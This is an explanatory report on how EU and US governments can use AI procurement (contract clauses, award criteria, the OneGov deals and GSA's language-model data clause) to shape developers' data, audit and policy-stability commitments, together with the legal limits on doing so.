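# Government procurement criteria as a lever on AI developers' incentives

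## Public purchasing and what it can ask of an AI supplier

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and construction work by government bodies from outside suppliers. Governments buy artificial intelligence either by licensing a developer's model or by paying a contractor to build a larger system around one. Because buyers can attach conditions to a purchase, procurement gives governments some influence even over companies they do not regulate. *Europe's €2 Trillion Lever* (Goudriaan, Vinge and Colclough, 2026) urges European governments to use that influence on the large technology companies, arguing that public demand helps determine which technologies companies develop and which standards become normal.

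Public buyers can set conditions on an AI product, such as its accuracy or security, and on the supplier's business. A supplier that agrees to a condition on its business makes a business-model commitment, which is a promise about how it earns money or runs its product. The main commitments for AI suppliers are to refrain from monetising customers' data, to allow audits and to keep policies stable.

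The effect of such a promise depends on whom it covers. A contract-level commitment binds the supplier only for the buyer's own data and use, while a company-wide commitment applies to all of the supplier's customers. If a ministry's contract keeps only its own documents out of a developer's training data, the developer can still train on everyone else's. If the developer stops training on any customer's documents, the ministry's purchase has had a spillover, an effect on customers who were not party to the contract.

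### Where a demand can enter a purchase

A typical purchase goes through qualification, specification, award, performance and, if the government keeps using what it bought, renewal. The buyer can make demands at each stage, within legal limits that differ between the United States and the European Union.

Qualification criteria determine who may bid. The General Services Administration (GSA) does much of the US government's central buying. Its guide for agencies, *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), limits cloud services to providers that hold or are seeking authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud products. Such conditions have force because a supplier that fails one cannot sell at all. But each added condition also leaves fewer qualified bidders, and a buyer with only one has little bargaining power.

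The specification describes what the buyer wants. It can include a demand about data as a product feature, for instance that a chat service delete prompts after thirty days. GSA advises agencies to start from the problem they need to solve rather than from a particular vendor, and to try a tool on a small group of users before buying it at scale. This pilot can also show whether the supplier can meet the specification.

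Award criteria are the factors a buyer uses to score competing bids. Suppose a city gives 10 points out of 100 for audit access. A bidder that refuses audits loses those 10 points but may still win on price. The criterion therefore gives bidders a reason to allow audits, but it doesn't guarantee that the winner will.

Performance clauses are terms the winning bidder must meet while carrying out the contract. If the buyer can detect a breach, it can withhold payment or end the contract. Many public bodies buy AI through a reseller or systems integrator, so the developer may not have signed the contract. The buyer then needs a flow-down clause, which requires the main contractor to pass the terms on to its own suppliers.

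By renewal the buyer knows the product well, and the supplier knows how hard the buyer would find it to leave.

In the United States, much of the bargaining over commercial AI now happens before any agency places an order. Under its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates prices and standard terms with software companies for the whole government. GSA's *OneGov IT* describes this as using more than $100 billion of yearly federal IT spending to negotiate as one buyer. Agencies must still obtain quotes and follow the ordinary ordering rules, but a clause in the central agreement can apply to every agency that orders under it. Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's buying arm, defended the approach at a webinar, saying that when agencies buy separately, they get different terms and the government loses leverage (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026).

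European buyers may also get more freedom to negotiate with bidders. The European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*, published in September 2026, sets out a regulation that would allow this and cut the number of procurement procedures from five to three. Freer negotiation matters for unusual terms because a buyer that cannot negotiate has to guess in advance which demands suppliers will accept, and a wrong guess can leave it with no bids.

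### The three commitments

Data monetisation means making money from a customer's data in addition to charging for the service, by training models on the data, selling it or using it for advertising. A clause prohibiting this could read: "The supplier shall not use the buyer's prompts, files or outputs to train models, sell them, or use them for advertising." This is a contract-level commitment. Replacing "the buyer's" with "any customer's" would make it company-wide and far more expensive, because the supplier would give up the value of all its customers' data.

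Audit access is the right of the buyer or an independent reviewer to inspect or test a system, its records and its documentation. A clause might read, "On thirty days' notice, the supplier shall give the buyer's chosen reviewer access to the system, its logs and its test records." Logs of the buyer's own use concern only the buyer, but other customers can also learn from tests of the underlying model if the developer sells them the same model and the contract lets the reviewer publish the results.

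A supplier that offers stable policies promises not to change the model, terms, price or usage policy (the developer's rules on what customers may do with its models) without notice or consent. Developers replace models often, so an agency that tested one model in spring may be using another by autumn. A clause might read: "The supplier shall give ninety days' notice before changing the model, the price or the usage policy, and the buyer may then leave without charge." Giving notice takes little effort, but keeping an old model running for one customer takes computing capacity and staff time.

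The commitments also depend on one another. Without audit access, the buyer cannot check whether the supplier is keeping a promise about data, and the supplier can drop that promise if it is free to change its terms at will.

### The supplier's choice

A supplier that receives such a demand can be expected to compare two sums, and to accept when

*margin on public sales + wider gain > cost of compliance + income given up*

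The wider gain covers reputation and any private customers attracted by the same protection. Research on green building and energy labels gives some idea of how large this gain can be. The income given up should include only what the supplier would have kept by refusing, because a supplier that refuses and loses the government as a customer also loses the government's data.

A supplier can comply with a purchasing requirement by changing its product for every customer or by creating a government-only version, which can be a separate product or a separate set of terms. If the government-only version costs less, only public buyers benefit.

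In an example with invented numbers, a supplier has yearly sales of $1 billion and a profit margin of 40%. It earns a further $60 million a year from customers' data, spread evenly across its sales. A government asks it to stop using the data this way. Stopping for all customers would cost $5 million a year in compliance and bring in $10 million of profit from private customers who value privacy. A government-only version would attract no extra private customers, but the supplier would keep its income from private customers' data. The table shows the supplier's yearly gain or loss compared with refusing.

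| Public share of sales | Yearly cost of a separate version | Result of a government-only version | Result of changing the whole product | Supplier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10m | +$10m | −$32m | Government-only version |
| 5% | $40m | −$20m | −$32m | Refuse |
| 40% | $10m | +$150m | +$129m | Government-only version |
| 40% | $40m | +$120m | +$129m | Change the whole product |

If public buyers make up 5% of the supplier's sales, they bring in $50 million, of which $20 million is margin. That margin would cover a separate version costing $10 million, but not one costing $40 million. Changing the whole product would secure the $20 million and add $10 million of new profit, but the supplier would spend $5 million on compliance and lose $57 million in data income from private customers, for a net loss of $32 million. At a 40% share, the public margin is $160 million, and the supplier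 will comply, either with a separate version or by changing the whole product.

The public margin is the same whether the supplier separates its government product or changes the whole product, so it determines whether the supplier sells to the government at all but does not by itself favour the company-wide change. The supplier changes the whole product only if the cost of separation plus the wider gain exceeds the cost of compliance plus the data income from private customers. In the last row, the first sum is $50 million and the second is $41 million. The larger public share helps only because it leaves fewer private customers whose data the supplier could sell or train on. A government that wants company-wide change may therefore achieve more by making separation difficult, for example by insisting on the ordinary commercial product, than by spending more.

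Developers have already built much of the separation between their government and commercial products. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) describes Claude for Government, generally available since 30 September 2026, as having nearly the same features as the commercial product at FedRAMP's High security level. Carahsoft's reseller page *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* advertises a government edition of ChatGPT that keeps data in the United States. Security rules account for much of this separation, but once a separate edition exists, adding a contract-level promise about data costs little, so the real market looks more like the rows with cheap separation.

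Anthropic is also seeking FedRAMP Moderate authorisation for Claude Enterprise, the product it sells to private companies. If agencies buy that product instead of a special government edition, the changes Anthropic makes to satisfy them are more likely to reach other customers.

A supplier may also accept a demand because it requires no change. When OpenAI first offered ChatGPT to the whole federal workforce in August 2025, its *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce* stated that ChatGPT Enterprise already did not train on business customers' data and that the same safeguard would cover federal users. The government got a useful protection without OpenAI having to change its practice. Any claim that procurement changed a supplier's conduct therefore has to start from what the supplier was already doing.

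### How much governments buy

The European Commission puts public procurement at around 15% of the EU's GDP, and Goudriaan and colleagues put it at more than 14%, or about €2 trillion a year. These totals include roads, medicines and school meals. Goudriaan and colleagues infer that a significant part must go to digital systems, but they give no figure for that part or for AI. The spending is also split among a great many separate buyers.

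*Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) counted 1,743 US federal AI contracts, with $7.2 billion obligated (legally committed), up from $675 million in 2024. The contracts would be worth $91.8 billion if agencies used them in full. A second article on the same data, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), gives the 2024 figure as $355 million, but only $675 million fits the 966% rise that both articles report.

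The Department of Defense holds 98.9% of the potential value of federal AI contracts. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) reports that its contracts rose from 254 in 2022 to 657 in 2024 and 1,319 in 2026. All other agencies together account for roughly $1.1 billion, including $197 million at the Department of Commerce, $138 million at Health and Human Services and $45 million at NASA, according to Denford and colleagues. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the dominant vendors by contract value. These are mostly contractors and integrators rather than model developers, so flow-down matters a great deal in this market.

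The developers' revenue has outgrown these sums. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a pace of about $68 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion in October, some $20 billion below earlier reports, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If all the obligated federal money had gone to these two companies, it would have equalled about 6% of their combined yearly revenue. The true share is much smaller, since most of the contract value went elsewhere and obligations can cover several years of work. The Pentagon's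 contract with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, was about 0.3% of the company's annualised revenue.

Anthropic's latest federal discount allows another rough check. The company cites an estimate that the 40% discount will save the government $1 billion. If that means 40% of the list price, the government would pay Anthropic about $1.5 billion over the offer's roughly 27 months, or about $670 million a year. That is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue, well below even the smaller share in the invented example. The margin on those sales may also be thin. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had returned to an operating loss.

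Revenue from a single government is unlikely to cover the cost of a company-wide change. A developer may still value government customers for prestige, security work or goodwill in Washington, which all count toward the wider gain in the inequality.

### The one-dollar deals

The best-known federal AI purchases brought the developers almost no money at first. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Anthropic and Google followed with similar offers, and in September GSA (2025) added xAI's Grok at $0.42 for eighteen months. Some later descriptions of the $1 offers give the price per user instead of per agency, but even a dollar for each of the 3.5 million federal employees GSA counts as having access would total only $3.5 million.

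The two largest of these offers, from OpenAI and Anthropic, have ended. Both companies now charge agencies a discounted rate per token, the small unit of text by which developers measure use. The other suppliers still charge nominal prices.

| Supplier | Opening price | Status on 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | $1 | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | $1 | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
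| Google (Gemini) | $0.47 per agency | Same price until February 2027 |
| xAI (Grok) | $0.42 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |

If a supplier charges the government almost nothing, the margin on public sales drops out of the inequality. The supplier instead gains adoption and the chance to charge later. In the invented example with a 5% public share, the supplier spends $30 million a year to serve the government. If it gives away the first year and then earns its usual $20 million annual margin, it breaks even after two and a half years, including the free one. If it must also provide a government-only version at $10 million a year, it breaks even after five. A costly demand therefore makes a cheap introductory offer harder to justify, unless the supplier expects the customer to stay for a long time.

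Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that agencies will stay with their suppliers. She told the webinar covered by FedScoop that lock-in, a buyer's dependence on a supplier that has become hard to replace, need not be technical, because people build up projects and habits in one tool and "it's just such a pain to migrate". Federal acquisition rules already warn about below-cost entry prices for this reason. In March 2026, Tillipman advised agencies to secure terms while the promotional prices lasted, writing that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". Leaving a supplier also carries the risk that employees may move to private accounts, which takes government data outside the contract's protections. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation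 had not approved.

GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in, since agencies can choose among products and must still follow the usual ordering rules. The renewals lend that some support. The new OpenAI agreement has no platform fee or minimum spend (GSA 2026), and MeriTalk reports that OpenAI also waived its standard $15 monthly fee per user. Anthropic's agreement has no minimum spend either. Agencies that dislike the new prices can try Gemini or Grok for pennies until early 2027. Agencies are therefore free to leave, but it is less clear whether they would as their usage grows. Anthropic says that use of Claude across civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year.

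Freedom to leave also weakens an agency's bargaining position, because an agency that promises no minimum spend offers the supplier no assured income in return for accepting a difficult term. The new prices are also less predictable. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites the analyst firm Gartner's warning that charging by use makes costs hard to forecast, because vendors reveal little about how they count and bill tokens. GSA calls the OpenAI offer "stable, discounted pricing", but a percentage discount keeps the price stable only while the list price stays the same.

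By Tillipman's argument, the time to ask for data, audit and stability terms was the promotional year, when developers most wanted to enter the federal market. OpenAI's business customers already had the protection against training on their data that the government received. In a separate article, Tillipman (2026) concludes that the government has been unable to secure adequate transparency and inspection rights when it buys AI through commercial channels. The OpenAI renewal, however, incorporates GSA's own AI terms for safeguarding government data. The Google, xAI and Perplexity offers expire in February and March 2027, and GSA will have to settle terms with those companies while federal staff are already using their products.

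## Legal limits on requiring business-model commitments

Public buyers in the European Union and the United States may set terms for the product they buy and for how the supplier handles their data. They are on weaker legal ground when they make demands about the supplier's business with other customers. EU law sets this limit through a single test, the link to the subject matter, which requires a procurement criterion to concern what the authority is buying rather than the bidder's general conduct. US law has no such test, but similar limits follow from a preference for commercial terms, the scope of the president's statutory powers, the First Amendment and, for states and cities, the supremacy of federal law.

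### The link to the subject matter

Most large public purchases in the EU fall under *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). Under Article 67, an authority must choose the most economically advantageous tender, which it may identify by weighing quality against price. Quality can include environmental and social aspects, if each criterion is linked to the subject matter of the contract. The directive defines this link broadly, covering any criterion that relates to the goods or services under the contract "in any respect and at any stage of their life cycle". A criterion can therefore concern how a company made, provided or traded a product, even if the process does not change the product itself.

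The outer limit in European Union law is in recital 97, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles. It excludes criteria on "general corporate policy" because such a policy does not characterise the specific process of making or providing what the authority buys. For example, a buyer may not require bidders to have a particular policy on corporate social or environmental responsibility. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

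The required link to the contract's subject matter also applies to specifications and performance clauses, so a buyer cannot make an unlawful award criterion lawful by moving it into the contract. Any production-process requirement in a specification must also be proportionate to the contract's value and objectives.

The rule developed through disputes over buses, electricity and coffee. In 1997 Helsinki invited bids to run a city bus route. It offered up to 86 points for price and up to 10 for the quality of the fleet, including points for low nitrogen oxide emissions and low noise. Concordia, then called Swebus, made the cheapest offer, but the city's own operator, HKL, won with 92.69 points to Concordia's 88.56 because its fleet scored higher. Concordia objected that only HKL could realistically earn the emissions points. Finland had one natural gas filling station, which could supply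 about 15 buses, and HKL had just ordered 11.

In *Concordia Bus Finland* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld Helsinki's criteria and held that a public buyer may score environmental qualities on four conditions. The criteria must be linked to the subject matter of the contract, must not give the authority unrestricted freedom of choice, must appear in the tender documents, and must respect basic principles of EU law such as non-discrimination. The court rejected the European Commission's argument that each criterion must also bring the buyer a direct economic advantage. It also held that a criterion does not breach equal treatment just because few companies can meet it. A city that wants to score AI suppliers on data protection therefore need not prove that the protection saves money, or wait until most developers offer it.

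The electricity dispute came from Austria, where the federal government wanted power for its offices in the state of Carinthia. The offices were likely to use about 22.5 gigawatt hours a year. Price counted for 55% of the score and renewable energy for 45%, but bidders earned the renewable points based on how much green electricity they could supply to any customers beyond those 22.5 gigawatt hours. The winning group reported 3,406 gigawatt hours, about 150 times what the offices needed.

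In *EVN Wienstrom*, the European Court of Justice (2003) accepted the 45% weighting, and it did not object that the criterion might not increase the production of renewable power. But the court ruled the criterion unlawful because it measured electricity for other customers, which had no link to the contract, and favoured large producers over smaller ones that could fill the whole order. The government had also admitted that it could not check where the electricity came from, and the court held that a buyer may not score claims it cannot verify.

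According to the same judgment, an authority must cancel the entire tender if a review body annuls an award criterion as unlawful. Losing bidders therefore have good reason to look for a criterion that demands more than the law allows.

In 2008 the Dutch province of North Holland sought a supplier of coffee machines and ingredients, for a contract worth about €760,000. It required coffee and tea with the EKO label for organic products and the Max Havelaar label for fair trade. Bidders could earn up to 15 points for milk, sugar and cocoa with those labels. Bidders themselves also had to meet "criteria concerning sustainable purchasing and socially responsible business" or be excluded.

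In *European Commission v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2012), the European Court of Justice held that fair trade could be an award criterion because it covered only the ingredients for this contract, not the bidders' general purchasing policy. But the province had wrongly named labels without listing the standards behind them or accepting other proof. The 2014 directive is more relaxed about labels, though buyers must still accept equivalents. The court rejected the requirement of socially responsible business because the law contained a closed list of the ways a buyer could test a bidder's professional ability, and responsible business was not on it. The wording was also too vague for bidders to know what they had to show.

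So North Holland could ask for fair-trade sugar in its own machines, but not for a supplier that did business responsibly in general. A ministry that asked for "a responsible AI company" would face the same two objections.

EU buyers have one way to take a company's wider conduct into account, which is to exclude a bidder for grave professional misconduct or serious failings in earlier public contracts. A developer might be excluded for breaking privacy law, but not for lawfully training on customers' data. An excluded company can regain eligibility by showing that it has dealt with the problem, for instance by replacing staff, setting up reporting systems or creating an internal audit body. Exclusion can therefore lead to company-wide reform, but only after wrongdoing, and minor irregularities will rarely justify exclusion.

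### Federal agencies and the president

US federal agencies face a different obstacle under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. In that act, Congress encouraged agencies to buy ordinary commercial products instead of commissioning their own, and it limited the special terms agencies could impose in order to attract commercial sellers. A contract for a commercial product should, as far as practicable, contain only clauses that a law or executive order requires and clauses consistent with standard commercial practice. Under the implementing regulations, a contracting officer has needed a waiver to depart from customary practice. For software, the starting point is the licence that the vendor offers the public.

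This standard changes with commercial practice. If private customers persuade developers to offer ninety days' notice before retiring a model, agencies can ask for the same notice without special permission. But an agency that wants a term no other customer has obtained has to justify it.

The exception for executive orders lets the president require terms that depart from commercial practice. Presidents usually base such orders on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which allows them to set policies they consider necessary to carry out the act. The act's stated purpose is an economical and efficient procurement system, and courts have asked whether an order is closely enough connected to that purpose.

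The leading case for a broad reading of the president's procurement power is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had ordered agencies to deny contracts worth more than $5 million to companies that did not follow his wage and price guidelines. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order, reasoning that restraint by contractors would probably lower what the government paid. The guidelines applied to a company's pay and prices generally, so *Kahn* gives some support to company-wide conditions.

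Judges were less receptive to President Biden's vaccine mandate. His September 2021 order required COVID-19 vaccination for employees who worked on federal contracts or alongside people who did. The government argued that vaccinated workforces would lose fewer days to illness and so deliver work more cheaply. The appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits left injunctions against the mandate in force, though not all at full breadth. The Fifth Circuit required clear authority from Congress for so large an intervention in employees' private medical decisions. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023 and found the link to economy and efficiency sufficient. Biden withdrew the mandate the following month, the Ninth Circuit then vacated its ruling as moot, and the Supreme Court never resolved the conflict.

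A later dispute makes results under the test look even harder to predict. When Biden set a $15 minimum wage for contractors' staff, the Fifth Circuit accepted his authority and the Ninth rejected it, each reversing the side it had taken on the vaccine mandate. The Tenth Circuit also sided with the government. A president who wanted new data terms in AI contracts would have a strong legal case if the terms protected government data. An order about private customers' data would need to be justified by savings or reliability, and a court might not accept that justification.

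Congress could avoid the economy-and-efficiency test by passing a statute, but the statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to two, a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that the policy would alienate the people they were trying to help and limit what they could say in work they paid for themselves. The government may decide which activities it pays for, but it may not use the funding to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme.

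That case concerned grants. When the government buys services, its interests as a customer also count, but contractors keep free-speech rights. The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that officials may not end a contract simply to punish a contractor's speech. Anthropic brought free-speech claims against the Pentagon in 2026. These rights matter for business models because advertising is a form of speech, and data use may be too. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down Vermont's restrictions on selling pharmacy records and using them for marketing. A developer could argue from *Sorrell* that training on lawfully obtained text deserves similar protection.

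### States as buyers and as regulators

A state or city that buys AI must also stay out of fields that Congress has reserved for federal law. The Supreme Court has distinguished between a state that acts like any other customer and one that uses its spending to regulate.

*Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) concerned a Wisconsin law that barred companies from state contracts for three years if they had repeatedly broken federal labour law. The Supreme Court unanimously treated the ban as a punishment for conduct that Congress had left to a federal agency, rejecting the state's description of it as a choice about whom to do business with. The ban did not depend on how well a company would perform a particular contract.

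Seven years later, in *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court unanimously upheld a labour condition. A Massachusetts authority was cleaning up the harbour under a court order and needed to avoid strikes and delays, so it required every contractor on the project to accept an agreement with the construction unions. Although the subject was again labour relations, the Court allowed the condition because a private owner could have made the same demand for the same reasons and because it covered only one project.

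Massachusetts was less successful with a 1996 law that largely barred state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. The law set a condition on a supplier's whole business, unrelated to the goods or services the state was buying. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck it down because it interfered with federal sanctions against Burma.

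In all three cases the challengers relied on an existing federal law. Where Congress has not displaced state rules on a subject, *Gould* does not stop a state from asking about it, and the state may have more freedom than an EU authority. The reach of any federal law on AI therefore matters to state buyers as well as state regulators.

### The World Trade Organization agreement

The EU and the United States have also accepted limits in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which covers contracts above certain values awarded by the public bodies each party has listed. Any condition for taking part in these contracts must be essential to ensuring that the supplier has the legal and financial capacity and the commercial and technical ability to do the work. A developer can run a reliable translation service for a ministry while selling advertisements elsewhere,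 so a company-wide ban on advertising would be hard to defend as a condition for taking part.

The agreement gives buyers more room in specifications and award criteria. Specifications may not create unnecessary obstacles to trade, but buyers may assess criteria such as quality, technical merit and environmental characteristics. Parties may not demand offsets, such as local investment or technology transfer, in return for a contract. For sensitive AI systems, a government might invoke the agreement's exceptions for national security and for measures needed to protect public order or safety.

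The EU and Japan invoked these limits against Massachusetts's Burma law, complaining to the World Trade Organization that it imposed conditions unrelated to suppliers' ability to perform. They suspended the case after a US court blocked the law, and the panel never ruled.

### Four sample demands

The following four demands on an AI supplier, ordered from narrowest to widest, show where these limits fall for ordinary civilian purchases.

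| Demand | EU authority | US federal agency | US state or city |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the buyer's data | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Audit of the model supplied | Safe if proportionate | Doubtful without a waiver or a legal mandate | Mostly safe |
| No training on any customer's data | Doubtful if limited to the model supplied; otherwise unlawful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| No advertising anywhere in the company | Unlawful | Very probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |

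A demand that the supplier not train on the buyer's data concerns how it provides the service to this buyer, so it has the link to the contract that EU law requires. It is also common in commercial contracts, including OpenAI's with its business customers. The remaining risk is poor drafting. A criterion that rewarded "respect for public data" would be as vague as the Dutch province's "responsible business" requirement. The buyer should state whether the demand covers prompts, uploaded files, outputs or all of them, and whether the supplier may still use them to fix faults. If an EU authority gives points for the promise, it must also ask for evidence that it can check, such as technical documentation or an independent auditor's report.

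**Audit of the model supplied.** In the EU, an audit of the purchased system clearly concerns the subject matter of the contract, but proportionality is harder to show. A town that buys a chatbot for its library could reasonably ask to test it and read its documentation, but would struggle to justify demanding the developer's source code and complete training data. An audit is harder for a US federal agency to demand because independent inspection is not a standard term in commercial AI contracts, which helps explain the inadequate inspection rights that Tillipman found. A statute or presidential order could require such audits, and the connection with economy and efficiency would be easy to show because the government would be checking that it gets what it pays for. States are in a similar position to the authority in *Boston Harbor*, although their own procurement laws may add restrictions.

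A general promise not to train on any customer's data fails as a criterion in the EU for the same reason the Austrian criterion did. A buyer that awards points for how a developer treats its other customers is scoring something outside the contract. However, developers make models by training them, so the source of the training data is arguably part of the "specific process of production", just as fair-trade terms were part of how the sugar reached North Holland's coffee machines. An authority could therefore set a narrower condition, that the developer had not trained *the model on offer* on customers' data without their consent. If the developer sells one model to everybody, this would in practice protect many other customers too, but the developer could still train its next model on their data.

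The three European judgments do not settle whether this version is lawful. A rival bidder would argue that it is really a requirement about corporate policy. The authority's best reply would be that it serves the authority's own interest in the product, such as avoiding a model that repeats another customer's confidential text. A US agency would have to overcome the preference for commercial terms, and an executive order would need a similar reason connected with the government's own use. For a state, much would depend on whether a federal law had preempted state action on the subject.

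A requirement that AI suppliers sell no advertising in any part of their business would exclude Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. Google's Gemini is on sale to federal agencies, and they could no longer buy it under this requirement, however well it performed. In the EU, recital 97 excludes criteria like this one, which concern general corporate policy. In the United States, the requirement would use a contract to restrict speech outside that contract, and it has little to do with economical buying. If the excluded suppliers were mostly foreign, their governments might also complain under the trade agreement. A buyer can safely prohibit advertisements in the product it buys and any use of its own data to target advertisements elsewhere.

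### The argument over loosening the European rule

Scholars disagree about whether the link to the subject matter should be this strict. In *The Link to the Subject Matter*, Abby Semple (2015) asked whether the rule had become a "glass ceiling" for sustainable public contracts. Private customers can refuse to deal with a company because of its conduct, and critics of the rule see little reason why a public body should have to ignore conduct it helps to finance. Under *EVN Wienstrom*, a buyer's criterion does not have to achieve its wider purpose, yet the buyer may not look at the supplier's other sales, where most of the effect would have to occur. For AI, the rule steers authorities towards contract-level commitments, which a developer can satisfy with a government-only version of its product.

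Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement and competition lawyer, argues in *Truly Competitive Public Procurement as a Europe 2020 Lever* (2016) for restraint in using procurement for other policy goals, because doing so can damage competition. A loose rule would make it easier for officials to write criteria around a favoured bidder. It would also burden small companies by making them reorganise their whole business to win one contract. If conduct is harmful enough to prohibit, a legislature can prohibit it for every company, including those that never sell to the state.

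McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* describes a leaked draft of the Commission's 2026 reform that would have recognised indirect as well as direct links between criteria and the subject matter of the contract, mainly to remove doubts about supply-chain criteria. This wording would strengthen the case for conditions on how a developer trained the model it is selling, but it would not clearly permit criteria on advertising or other company-wide policies.

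The case for restraint is stronger for AI than it was for coffee. A supplier can put fair-trade sugar in one province's machines and ordinary sugar in another's, but a developer that trains a single model for all its customers can't vary the training data in the same way. If one city insists that the model contain no customer data and another wants a model trained on its residents' dialect and past enquiries, the developer may have to lose one of them or pay for a second model. Because customers share the model, one authority's demand could protect everyone else, but a small authority could also impose its preferences on customers who had no say in them.

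## The US General Services Administration's data clause for language models

GSA's standard contract clause for buying large language models took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001 after GSA's acquisition regulation, restricts how suppliers use government data, gives the government a right to test the model, and requires notice of certain changes. GSA published two earlier drafts, and suppliers won large concessions between the first draft and the final text.

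### From a White House memo to a contract clause

The clause grew out of a memo that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to federal agencies in April 2025. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, told agencies to give vendors clear requirements and make sure the AI they bought gave consistent results. Agencies had to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, and favour AI developed and produced in the United States. The memo left each agency to turn these instructions into contract terms. GSA could write those terms once for all agencies. MeriTalk reports that Koses, GSA's procurement chief, saw standard AI terms as the next step for the OneGov agreements.

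The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March. It covered every kind of AI, including tools that contractors themselves used for government work. Suppliers had to license their systems "for any lawful Government purpose", and a system could "not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's own policies. Developers would not have had to retrain their models. In a client note, the law firm Baker Botts concluded that the bar on refusals targeted the filters and instructions that developers place around a model, and linked the bar to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept a similar term.

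The March draft also allowed only "American AI Systems" and prohibited components that foreign entities had made, developed or controlled. Baker Botts doubted that anyone could apply this rule. A typical system might combine an American company's model with training data labelled in Kenya, chips fabricated in Taiwan and open-source code from laboratories around the world.

Tillipman thought GSA had identified real problems, including weak exit rights and too little authority to test AI systems. But in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), she objected that GSA had put ordinary buyer protections in the same clause as sourcing rules, political conditions and control over how the product operates.

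After a 14-day comment period, GSA had planned to add the draft directly to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies order. GSA extended the comment deadline to 3 April and postponed the change, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

The second draft appeared on 17 June in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with comments due by 3 August. GSA narrowed the subject from AI systems in general to data in language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it also narrowed the licence for any lawful purpose and exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties. The government would have to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. The draft also dropped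 the bar on refusals, which had been part of the licence. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence and the move from an American-only rule to screening foreign ownership by risk, but PSC (2026) wanted a phased introduction and narrower government ownership of data and intellectual property.

Some commenters still objected to GSA's revised clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports over 75 comments. Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule, calling its obligations "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices in the commercial market". Palantir's argument relies on Congress's preference for commercial terms, so it is stronger against unusual duties than against the ban on training with government data.

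GSA adopted the third text without first completing a formal rulemaking. At the end of September it issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulation for a whole category of contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that a deviation operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a regulation. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts.

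| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All AI, including contractors' internal tools | Language models that process government data | Language models the government buys |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose; no refusals under supplier policy | Narrower | Broad licence and bar on refusals gone |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Screening by risk | Foreign-control rules, with relief for some open models |
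| Duties beyond the main contractor | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Flow-down by role in the supply chain | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

Most of the changes helped suppliers, whose bargaining position helps explain why. Baker Botts had warned that developers with little federal revenue might leave GSA's contracts rather than accept the March terms. The largest developers could credibly threaten to leave, since a rough estimate puts federal sales at around 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Wilkinson reported that GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic on 27 October, eight days after the final clause took effect.

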